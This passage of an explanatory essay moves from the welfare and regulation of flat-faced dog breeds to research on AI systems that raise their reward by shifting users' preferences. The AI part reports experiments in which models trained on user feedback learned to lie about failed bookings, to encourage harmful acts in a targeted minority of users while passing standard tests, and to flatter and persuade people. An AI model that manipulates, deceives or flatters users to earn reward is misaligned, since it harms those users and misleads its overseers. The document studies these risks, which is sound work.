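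Vets know what a healthy airway sounds like, so they were well placed to correct owners and breeders. McGreevy and colleagues argue that vets had a financial reason not to, because practices earn their income by diagnosing and treating disease, and flat-faced dogs have a lot of it. They add that some vets breed or show these dogs themselves, that others have ties to kennel clubs, and that few like to tell a devoted client that the dog was a bad choice. Routine airway surgery and planned caesareans may also make the conditions that lead to them seem normal.

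This part of the explanation is plausible but has had little testing. McGreevy and colleagues show that the incentive exists, but cite no measurement of how much it changes what vets say. They also acknowledge that many individual vets have campaigned hard against extreme breeding, and in interviews, British vets have described their distress at "fighting fires" when they could not prevent the harm. In addition, most owners first take a dog to the vet after buying it, too late for advice about which breed to choose.

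Packer and colleagues' preferred explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash. An owner who believes both "I would never harm my dog" and "I paid someone to breed a dog that cannot breathe properly" can relieve the discomfort by deciding that other people's Pugs are ill but this one is fine. Strong attachment would make the clash more painful, so it might make owners even less likely to see the harm.

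However, the survey did not measure dissonance, and ordinary optimism would produce much the same answers, just as most people rate themselves as better than average drivers. The wrong baseline is the better supported explanation, since owners give it themselves when researchers ask about the noise. It also suggests that more specific questions would help. Owners who answered "no" to a general question about breathing problems still gave accurate enough answers when asked how often the dog panted heavily or choked on its food.

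### Sales figures and preferences

British registrations of French Bulldogs have risen steeply, but the market seldom offers buyers a choice between more and less extreme versions of the breed. Youens and colleagues offered people that choice to test whether they wanted what breeders were producing. They used an AI image generator and photo-editing software to make three pictures each of a French Bulldog, a Pug and a Bulldog. One showed a dog typical of the breed today, one showed a dog with a longer muzzle and tail and shallower skin folds, and one showed a dog more extreme than the typical one. In early 2024, a sample of 4,899 British adults scored each picture from 1 to 10.

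People preferred the less extreme dog in all three breeds and on all five questions: how happy the dog made them feel, how attractive it was, how healthy it looked, how ethically bred it seemed, and how much they would like to own it. For French Bulldogs, average attractiveness was 5.3 for the less extreme version, 3.2 for the typical one and 2.1 for the most extreme. Owners of purebred flat-faced dogs rated every picture higher than other people did, but ranked the three versions in the same order. When asked how much they would like to own the Pug, these owners gave the less extreme version an average of 5.5 and the typical one 4.4.

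The sample was far from representative. Women made up 91% of it, one in five participants worked with animals, and the researchers recruited partly through vets and animal charities. Participants also saw the three versions side by side, always in the same order, while answering questions about health and ethics, which may have hinted at the approved answer. And giving a picture a high score doesn't commit anyone to buying that dog. Still, the people most likely to buy such a dog ranked the pictures the same way as everyone else, which is hard to explain by the sample alone.

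Economists infer what people want from what they buy, and call the result *revealed preference*. But a purchase shows only that the buyer preferred it to the other options on sale and to keeping the money. Moderate versions of these breeds are uncommon among the purebred dogs that researchers have measured, so someone who wants a small, sociable dog with a round head and large eyes may accept a very short muzzle to get one. The sale does not show which of the dog's features the buyer would have changed.

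However, in earlier studies, owners of flat-faced breeds said that looks had mattered more in their choice than health or lifespan, and owners of the most extreme breeds rated flat faces as more desirable than other owners did. So some buyers do want a flat face, though perhaps not as flat as the ones they get, and some may have come to like it by living with it. An experiment that offered flatter-faced and longer-faced puppies at the same price would show more about what buyers want than surveys or registrations can. Without one, breeders who took rising sales as a sign of satisfied customers had no sales of longer-faced puppies to compare them with.

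### From warnings to records

People had been pointing out the harm for a long time. In 1868 Darwin used the word "monstrosities" for the heads of the bulldog and the pug. In the early 1900s, according to Paul McGreevy and colleagues, dog breeders themselves complained that selection for "certain typical points" was producing "cripples and deformities" with "a sadly shortened duration of life". In 1999 McGreevy and Frank Nicholas identified five faults in pedigree dog breeding: some breed standards conflicted with welfare, breeders put too little weight on health, inherited defects were too common, small populations led to inbreeding, and vets had no financial reason to prevent inherited disease.

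None of this changed the direction of breeding. The early warnings were weak partly because nobody had counted how many dogs were affected. A breeder could answer a complaint about crippled Bulldogs by producing a lively one, and neither side could show which dog was typical. In 2007 McGreevy proposed monitoring how common inherited disorders were across the dog population, an outline of what became VetCompass.

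VetCompass works well as surveillance because it relies on notes vets write anyway. By 2019 it covered nearly 10 million animals from 1,100 practices. The owner never has to decide whether the dog is ill, and Pugs are compared with dogs of every kind, so a disorder that most of them share stands out.

The method still depends partly on people's judgement. A dog appears in the records only if somebody takes it to a vet, and a vet who regards snoring as normal in a Bulldog may not write it down. In the 2019 survey, 22.4% of Bulldog owners said a vet had diagnosed a skin-fold infection, while a VetCompass study of vet records put the figure at 7.8%. The survey covered the dog's whole life and the records a single year, and owners of sick dogs may have been more willing to answer, but Packer and colleagues also suggest that vets miss some cases. Owners seem to be reliable enough about events,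 such as a diagnosis or an operation, but less reliable when asked to judge their dog's health.

Better evidence did not quickly change demand either. By 2019 VetCompass researchers had published disease figures for French Bulldogs, Pugs and Bulldogs, yet British registrations of French Bulldogs and Bulldogs did not peak until about 2021.

### Testing what a dog can do

Records show how a breed is faring, but a breeder choosing between two dogs needs a way to judge each one. In November 2025 a group of British parliamentarians, the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Animal Welfare, launched the *Innate Health Assessment*. Its ten yes-or-no criteria are about functions that any dog should be able to perform, and they cover breathing, coping with heat, movement, eyes, skin, sleep and reproduction. One criterion is whether the animal can breathe at rest without audible effort. The assessor doesn't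 need equipment or have to be a vet.

The criteria are the same for every breed, so nobody can excuse a sign as normal for a Pug. They would also apply to a fashionable new cross, or to a Dachshund whose long back prevents it from moving normally, whereas a law that lists breeds by name would miss any it left out.

McGreevy and colleagues strongly recommend the assessment, but they argue from its design and report no trial of whether two assessors reach the same answer about the same dog. This matters because owners and breeders may do the assessment themselves, and someone who no longer notices a dog's snoring could honestly tick "yes". The specific wording should help, since owners did much better with specific questions in the 2019 survey. A yes-or-no test also cannot show a slow decline until the dog fails it, and a young dog may pass, have puppies, and fail two years later.

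### Breeding laws

Australian courts and regulators have begun to stop judging a dog's health by what is normal for its breed. In *Taylor v Lay* (2023), a New South Wales tribunal found that a Bulldog puppy with severe BOAS and a badly underdeveloped windpipe failed consumer law's guarantee that goods be of "acceptable quality". In June 2026 the state's veterinary board told vets to record such disease specifically and to disclose it to owners without playing it down as normal for the breed. The board also endorsed the Innate Health Assessment as a guide to whether an animal is fit to breed, because the state's breeding code requires fitness but doesn't define it.

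Rules can also discourage honest reporting. Since 2012 the UK Kennel Club has refused to register puppies born by caesarean to a bitch that has already had two. Packer and colleagues note that this gives breeders a reason not to report caesareans, and urge vets to report them directly.

The European Union has gone furthest, with its first law on the welfare of dogs and cats. The European Commission's 2023 draft banned breeding strategies that damage welfare, but added that the ban "shall not preclude the selection and breeding of brachycephalic dogs and cats" if breeders minimised the harm. *EU Adopts New Rules on Dog and Cat Welfare and Traceability*, a commentary by the British animal lawyers' group A-LAW, treats that clause as part of the deal that Parliament reached in November 2025 with the Council, which represents the member states.

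The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) omits the clause and contains no exception for flat-faced animals. Parliament approved it on 28 April 2026 by 558 votes to 35, with 52 abstentions (European Parliament, *Welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability*, 2026). The Council adopted it on 22 May without debate, with the Czech Republic abstaining (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts new regulation on welfare of cats and dogs*, 2026). The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 10 August and came into force twenty days later.

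From 1 July 2030, breeders may not breed from a dog with "excessive conformational traits" that put it or its offspring at high risk of poor welfare. Before breeding from a dog that might have such a trait, they must have the dog assessed by a vet or by a qualified person working under a vet's responsibility. From 1 July 2036, they must also minimise the risk of producing animals with harmful genotypes. A ban on mating dogs with their parents, grandparents, siblings or half-siblings applies from late August 2028, although authorities can make exceptions to preserve local breeds. That ban will prevent the worst matings, but it can do little about the inbreeding that most breeds have accumulated over generations.

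The final text has narrower exemptions than the draft, which A-LAW criticised for leaving out small breeders. A household that sells one or two litters a year is exempt from many of the housing and staffing rules, but not from the breeding rules. The rules do not cover someone who occasionally gives a litter away to family or neighbours without advertising online, or dogs for scientific research. Member states may adopt stricter rules, but they may not use them to keep out dogs from member states with laxer rules.

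The regulation's effect now depends on what counts as excessive. It names no breed and sets no minimum muzzle length. It leaves the definition to the Commission, which must consider scientific advice from the European Food Safety Authority and social and economic effects. EBCD's *New EU rules on the welfare and traceability of dogs and cats* (2026) reports that the authority was to start evaluating body shapes in 2026. A strict definition could rule out nearly every purebred Pug and force breeders to cross them with other dogs, while a lenient one could leave the breed much as it is.

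The Commission has until 30 June 2030 to adopt the definition, one day before the ban begins, and Parliament and the Council then normally have two months to object. If the Commission uses all its time, breeders and vets will at first have to interpret the ban for themselves. Shows must exclude dogs with excessive traits from August 2028, possibly almost two years before an official definition exists. The article on breeding does not prohibit a breeder's own vet from assessing a breeding dog, and that vet may have the conflict of interest that McGreevy and Nicholas described in 1999. The Commission must publish its first monitoring report by 2033 and evaluate the whole regulation by 2040.

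## Why an optimizer can gain by changing what people want

The Pug's blocked airway was a side effect of the flat face breeders wanted, and they gained nothing from the blockage itself. A system scored on people's satisfaction, however, can gain directly from changing what people want.

Suppose a video service measures a user's satisfaction each week on a scale from 0 to 1. The user likes long documentaries, which are scarce, and serving that taste yields 0.6 a week. The service could instead steer the user towards short comic clips, which it has in endless supply. For eight weeks the user is only half won over, and satisfaction is 0.4. After that the user likes clips, and satisfaction is 0.9. Over n weeks (eight or more), the totals are

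serving the present taste: 0.6n

changing the taste: 0.4 × 8 + 0.9 × (n − 8) = 0.9n − 4

The two totals are equal at about 13.3 weeks. After 13 weeks, serving the present taste is slightly ahead, by 7.8 to 7.7. After 14 weeks, changing it is ahead by 8.6 to 8.4, and after a year by 42.8 to 31.2. Because the gain recurs every week, even a small one eventually outweighs the one-time loss from making the change, if the system counts far enough ahead. Many systems give later rewards less weight. In this example, a system that discounts each week by more than about 11% relative to the week before would never make the change.

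The higher score does not mean the user is better off. Suppose the user, with their original taste, would have rated the clips at only 0.2 a week. By that rating, the year of clips is worth 10.4, well below the 31.2 from documentaries.

The example assumes that a service can change someone's tastes. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) give a general reason to think so in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, which is that people come to like what they do as well as doing what they like. According to research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), making a choice changes later preferences mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. A service should therefore find it easier to change someone's taste in videos than a firmly held conviction. How much AI systems actually change people's preferences has to be measured in experiments on people.

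### A model in which preferences can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* states the problem in general terms. Researchers usually use a *Markov decision process* to model a system that acts over time. At each step the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, the state changes with probabilities that depend on both, and the system receives a reward. The rule that sets the reward stays the same throughout, so if it represents a person's preferences, those preferences cannot change within the model.

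The paper adds a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward becomes R(s, a; θ), so the same action can score differently depending on the person's state of mind. The system's actions can also change that state of mind. The probability of moving to a new state of the world s′ and a new state of mind θ′ is

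T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every *policy* (rule for choosing actions) that maximises it makes θ develop differently from the baseline. The baseline is how θ would have developed if the system had done nothing. The influence can be good or bad. For example, a tutor rewarded for giving pupils a love of chemistry would also have an influence incentive.

The paper also proves a general version of the 13-week result for simple cases with two possible states of mind, predictable effects and a change of state that can't be reversed. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best available without it, a system that adds up satisfaction as it occurs will have an influence incentive once its *horizon*, the number of steps it counts, is long enough.

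Shortening the horizon does not always help. A misleading headline earns a click immediately but loses the reader's trust later, so the incentive to use one is strongest for a system with a short horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait. The paper also constructs a case in which influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

### Whose judgement should count

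Once preferences can change, the designer has to decide which version of the person judges each step. Three simple choices are

judging each moment by the preferences of that moment: R(s₀, a₀; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂; θ₂) + …

judging everything by the initial preferences: R(s₀, a₀; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁; θ₀) + R(s₂, a₂; θ₀) + …

judging everything by the final preferences, θ_H: R(s₀, a₀; θ_H) + R(s₁, a₁; θ_H) + R(s₂, a₂; θ_H) + …

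Judging each outcome by a person's preferences at the time can reward a system for changing those preferences, even though it sounds respectful. A recommender system does roughly this when it maximises clicks over a long period. In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. The total is positive by the third exposure, so the best policy by this measure is to convert him.

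This objective can even recommend influence that the person never wants. In another example, the person in one state of mind rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In the other, the ratings are 25 and 20. The person prefers to be left alone in both states. But constant influence keeps the person in the second state, where they rate both options higher, so it scores 20 per step after the first step, while leaving them alone scores 5.

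Optimizing for a person's final preferences is worse still, because it ignores their earlier objections. The usual way of training chatbots is similar, since people compare answers after reading them, when the answers may already have affected their judgement.

A system that optimizes for people's initial preferences can still have an incentive to influence them, sometimes by preserving a bad state of mind. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he begins to doubt. The system can also have an incentive to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system optimizing for that initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would be miserable.

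The paper compares eight objectives in all. The table shows what each would do with Bob and with the reluctant poet.

| Whose preferences count | Bob | The poet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Ignores all earlier objections |
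| The person's at the start | Leaves him as he started, even if that means keeping him a conspiracy theorist | Pushes him into poetry | Can block a change of mind |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Gives up on helping people to improve their preferences |
| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
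| The person's at each moment, counting one step only | Leaves him alone, unless he already believes | Pushes him into poetry | Misses later harm |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| Every version of the person must do at least as well as under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

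The last rule is the most cautious that still allows some influence. It would let a system help someone stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher if the undecided person, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst. Few real choices are so clear. For example, someone who has quit smoking may disagree with their smoking self about nearly everything a health assistant could do.

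No formula can settle the matter from the numbers alone. The paper also describes an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired woman to exercise. She does not want the nudges while she is tired, but once energised she wants them at all times. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so a rule that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also stops the trainer from getting her to exercise. These examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would in practice.

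Theoretical work in 2026 has broadened the problem but has not removed this choice. Kanwal and Tran argue for governing how preferences develop, so that changes stay free of manipulation and people endorse them on reflection. Someone must still decide which changes meet that standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population whose values change for many reasons, including the arrival of new generations.

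### Experiments with simulated users

An objective can reward influencing users even if the system never learns how to exploit this. Carroll and colleagues tested this in 2022 with simulated users of a recommender. Each user's taste was a position on a circle, and nearly all users started close together. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The simulated users also drifted towards tastes that they expected the recommender to serve well.

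One recommender learned to maximise engagement at the next step, and another to maximise it over the whole sequence. The long-horizon recommender gained more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71, but its choices scored −0.08 by the users' initial preferences, against 1.99 for the short-horizon one. Much like the service with the comic clips, it had moved the users to a different part of the circle and recommended what they now preferred. The short-horizon recommender moved them less far in the same direction. Carroll and colleagues chose the set-up to reveal the incentive, so the result shows that a recommender can learn such a strategy, but it doesn't show that commercial ones have.

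In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small language model that had already had safety training and repeatedly trained it to favor answers that simulated users gave a thumbs-up over those they gave a thumbs-down. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and theft when users seemed to want encouragement. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with their political views, however extreme.

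In the simulated therapy conversations, the team then made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from cues about their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sound advice. An average over all users would barely show the harm. Standard tests for offensive language and for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, often showed no change either. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training helped little. When the researchers filtered out conversations in which the model lied about bookings, it learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

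Another language model played the users, and the researchers had told it when to reward bad answers, so the experiment doesn't show how common such users are. The chatbot also mostly learned to exploit desires and blind spots that users already had. It came closest to changing what users wanted when they were unsure whether to try something harmful. With them, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of these users went ahead.

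### What work since 2025 adds

Later experiments have tested more kinds of persuasion, sometimes on real people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each audience member chose between two messages, and training moved the models towards the winning messages. Harmful content, such as false product claims and disinformation, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other, so success with an audience does not always require more falsehood.

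El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one written by a model before training and one by the same model after. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. What a model learns from a simulated audience can therefore carry over to people, at least a little. However, the study tested how persuasive the descriptions were, not whether they changed anyone's tastes.

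A system can learn to influence people without learning to deceive them. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small model by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. The model became better at persuading other language models, including some that had played no part in its training, partly by giving them more information.

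The strongest evidence from a working product comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the company's chatbot answers would receive a heart emoji, then used the prediction as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live randomized trial, giving the heart prediction a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

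The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell as the heart reward rose. Strong optimization also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often use a heart to end a pleasant conversation. The company changed its chatbot to draw a warmer response from real people, but these results do not show that people came to want something different.

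Training a system on real people's tastes over many months would be slow, but developers can use simulated users instead. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that reads a user's history and predicts how that user would react to a new item, including likes and written comments, so that a recommender can train against those predictions. The better such a simulator captures how earlier recommendations alter later reactions, the easier it will be for a long-horizon recommender to find a shift in users' tastes that increases its reward.

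### Systems that see only one exchange

The main reply to this worry is that many systems have no long-term objective. If training scores each answer only by the rating it receives, the first week of clips scores 0.4, while another week of documentaries scores 0.6. Such training gives the system no incentive to choose eight poor weeks for a later gain, because the scores for those weeks don't include that gain.

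This is right about slow shifts that lower reward at first, and the experiments give it some support. Carroll and colleagues' short-horizon recommender changed users' preferences less than their long-horizon one did. Williams and colleagues found no clear increase in harm when they trained over as many as ten steps, though they blame unstable training and expect better methods to change that. But the harm in their main results arose in conversations of one or two turns, so training over short horizons does not prevent influence that raises reward immediately. Repeated influence of this kind could also change a person over time, even if training never rewards the final result.

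A score for a single exchange can also include a prediction of what happens afterward. In 2016 YouTube chose each video partly by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows that choosing one item at a time by a long-term measure, then retraining on the results, can lead to the same policy as planning ahead.

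In the video example, suppose the service scores each choice by the user's total satisfaction over the following half-year. Among millions of users, a few will happen to have watched clips for seven weeks already. One more week raises their satisfaction to 0.9 a week, so clips score higher for them in the records, and the retrained system offers them clips. Clips then score higher for users who are six weeks in too, because the system will offer them clips again at seven weeks, and the next round of retraining reflects this. After about eight rounds, the system will offer clips to people who have never watched one, even though no version of it planned eight weeks ahead.

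The proof assumes that the system predicts the long-term measure accurately and that conditions stay stable. Real services seldom meet these assumptions, and they also filter and reorder recommendations for other reasons. Still, the length of time the measure covers matters more than the number of choices the system makes at once.

### Choosing between versions

Developers also compare versions of a system and keep the one that does best. A natural measure for a company is *retention*, the share of users still active after some period. Selecting for retention can bring back a long-term incentive even if each version learned only from single exchanges. Dog buyers similarly spread flat faces through a breed by choosing one puppy at a time.

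*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested the mechanism in a simple game. At each step a learner could cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point but raised its next reward by a full point. The learners trained only on the immediate reward, so they should have defected, and ordinary ones nearly always did.

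The researchers then trained many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many populations now learned to cooperate, especially large ones with frequent copying. A learner that happened to cooperate was often receiving the benefit of its previous move when the researchers measured its score, so it was more likely to be copied. The long-term incentive was already in the game, but it influenced behavior only through the copying. In a variant without copying, one common learning method also settled into cooperation in three of five runs, because it confused the effects of its current and previous moves.

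Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated news service. They built the simulation so that showing people a topic raised their interest in it, and people who disliked the top story used the service less. When the researchers copied the recommenders that best predicted clicks, accuracy improved faster, users' interests moved faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Because the simulation already made users change, it shows only that selection increased those changes. The increase appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy.

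Han and colleagues describe something close to this in a real company. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the predicted heart score correlated closely (0.95) with the change in hearts that users actually gave. They propose using the score, together with checks on safety and accuracy, to decide which versions to release. They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. This may only be because people who like the chatbot both give hearts and come back. Han and colleagues did not select versions by retention itself, which they say can be much harder to predict.

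When a company does select by retention, the length of the trial acts as the horizon. Suppose one version of the video service offers documentaries and another happens to push clips. In a four-week trial, the documentary version wins on total satisfaction by 2.4 to 1.6. In a 26-week trial, the clip version wins by 19.4 to 15.6. If the company looks only at satisfaction in the final week, the clip version wins any trial of nine weeks or more, because its first eight weeks, which are poor, no longer count.

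Retention is also a snapshot of this kind, but it falls when users leave during the poor weeks, and enough departures would make the clip version fail on this measure. Average satisfaction among the remaining users, however, can rise because dissatisfied people have left, as in the canteen that drove away its fussy eaters.

Like selection between dogs, selection between versions requires that the versions differ in how they change people, that the difference affect the measure enough to stand out from chance, and that developers build later versions from the winners. A company that compares three candidates over two weeks is unlikely to select for a slow change in taste, but one that tests hundreds of variants for months and keeps building on the most successful is much more likely to. Its managers might never find out, because retention figures do not show why people stayed.

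## What experiments show about AI changing people's values

Meta's chatbot received more hearts from its users, but that does not show that their wants changed. To find out whether an AI system changes people, researchers have to question them before and after they use it, and compare them with people who did not use it. Experiments of this kind have measured beliefs about facts or about what a policy would achieve, moral judgements of particular acts, habits such as whom a person asks for advice, and values. Values are general priorities, such as success or loyalty, that a person applies to many decisions.

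Preference shifts include changes in values but not changes in beliefs. A change in a moral judgement or habit may or may not be a preference shift, since it can happen because the person has learned something or because they now care about something else.

### Five minutes on a moral question

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and asked them to judge eight moderately immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who did the job badly. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After rating each act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again.

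For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and had secret instructions to shift the person's verdict. It argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. For the other four acts, a second chatbot chatted about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred dogs or cats.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 when 47 of the participants rated the acts again about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 at the follow-up, though only 26 people contributed to those figures. Ratings of the other four acts hardly changed. The researchers conclude that people did not notice the persuasion, because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing. That is weak evidence, since someone can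 notice an argument and still like whoever is making it.

A more serious difficulty is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way when people repeat them, because part of any extreme answer is chance (*regression to the mean*). Five minutes of thinking about an act might also soften a harsh verdict or harden a mild one, whatever the chatbot argued. The other four acts don't control for this, because participants never discussed them with anyone.

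The team checked for regression to the mean by splitting the undiscussed acts into those people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below it. Neither group's ratings had moved immediately after the conversations, so regression probably doesn't explain the short-term effect. Two weeks later, however, ratings of the high-rated undiscussed acts had fallen too. The discussed acts kept their new ratings over the same period, but the team did not report how far their total change still exceeded that of comparable undiscussed acts. This makes the evidence for a lasting effect weaker than the evidence for a short-term one.

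The chatbot had little effect on the punishments people wanted. With both directions combined, these shifted slightly right after the conversation, but the shift was gone two weeks later. Teng and colleagues point out that they had told the chatbot to try to change only the immorality ratings. Still, someone whose moral values had changed would presumably also want different punishments, so the experiment seems to have changed people's judgments of a few acts, and perhaps nothing more general.

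### Political beliefs, and how long they last

Experiments on political persuasion are much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Agreement moved roughly 9 to 12 points more among people who talked to leading models than in a control group.

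The models were more persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral outlook. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

One part of this study tested optimization for influence directly by training a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. The chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. For the leading commercial models, the gain was under one point.

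Many of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI still outperformed debaters who had since received extra coaching, but it lost this advantage when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. The advantage therefore seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

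These comparisons are all with people typing. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with ordinary campaign video ads of 30 to 60 seconds, using 5,267 participants and three policy issues, and found no difference in persuasive effect. A chatbot can therefore be more persuasive than a debating champion in text but no more persuasive than a short campaign ad.

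Most of the effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 trials, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 points, about 15% of its original size, after five to ten months, and the researchers detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months. If only 40% of the shift had remained after each month, roughly the rate in the 2025 trials, about 1% would have been left after five months. A small part of the change may therefore last much longer than the rest, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and different people. Neither result shows whether these remainders add up in someone who keeps having such conversations.

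Lasting influence can also be good for people. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in Science in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average. The model responded to each person's own reasons for believing the theory, and the reduction was still there two months later. Good evidence may have a longer-lasting effect than rhetoric, but the method does not guarantee a good result, since other researchers have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

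### Writing assistants

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side, and both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

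*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026, reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. The assistant completed people's sentences as they wrote, and their stated attitudes again moved towards its position. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* in Science News. Telling people beforehand that the assistant was biased did not prevent this shift.

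Warnings do seem to help against a chatbot that argues openly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. It persuaded people less when they had first read that its training data favoured the political party they opposed. A possible reason for the difference is that a reader can reject someone else's argument, while a person who accepts a suggested sentence has made the argument personally and may come to believe it. The ChatGPT warning also linked the bias to political opponents, which gives people a stronger reason to resist than a general notice of bias.

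### Flattery, apologies and habits

Experiments on sycophancy are more relevant to the worry about satisfaction scores, because users reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than humans did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants talked with a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives, and the chatbot either endorsed their behaviour or did not.

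Participants who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

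The experiments, however, compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, and included no neutral chatbot or group that had no conversation. Some of the gap could have arisen because the critical chatbot made people more willing to apologise. The experiments show that a chatbot's attitude affects people's willingness to apologise, but not that using a typical chatbot reduces it.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without AI, and they found the opposite effect. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it made decisions that were less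 far in the direction of their initial leaning than people who did not. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to forecast the result, and 82% expected the opposite.

The two findings are compatible. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot even more flattering, the moderating effect disappeared, so flattery did pull people towards what they already thought. In the ordinary version, useful information outweighed that pull. A chatbot may have less useful information to offer in a quarrel between friends, where it has heard only one side.

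Flattery also seems to matter less for political opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 people discussed a contested political topic with a chatbot by voice. The chatbot flattered nearly all of them, which affected how they felt about the conversation but not how much they changed their minds.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, since a single conversation cannot establish a habit. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. They generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the flattering chatbot than among those who used the neutral one.

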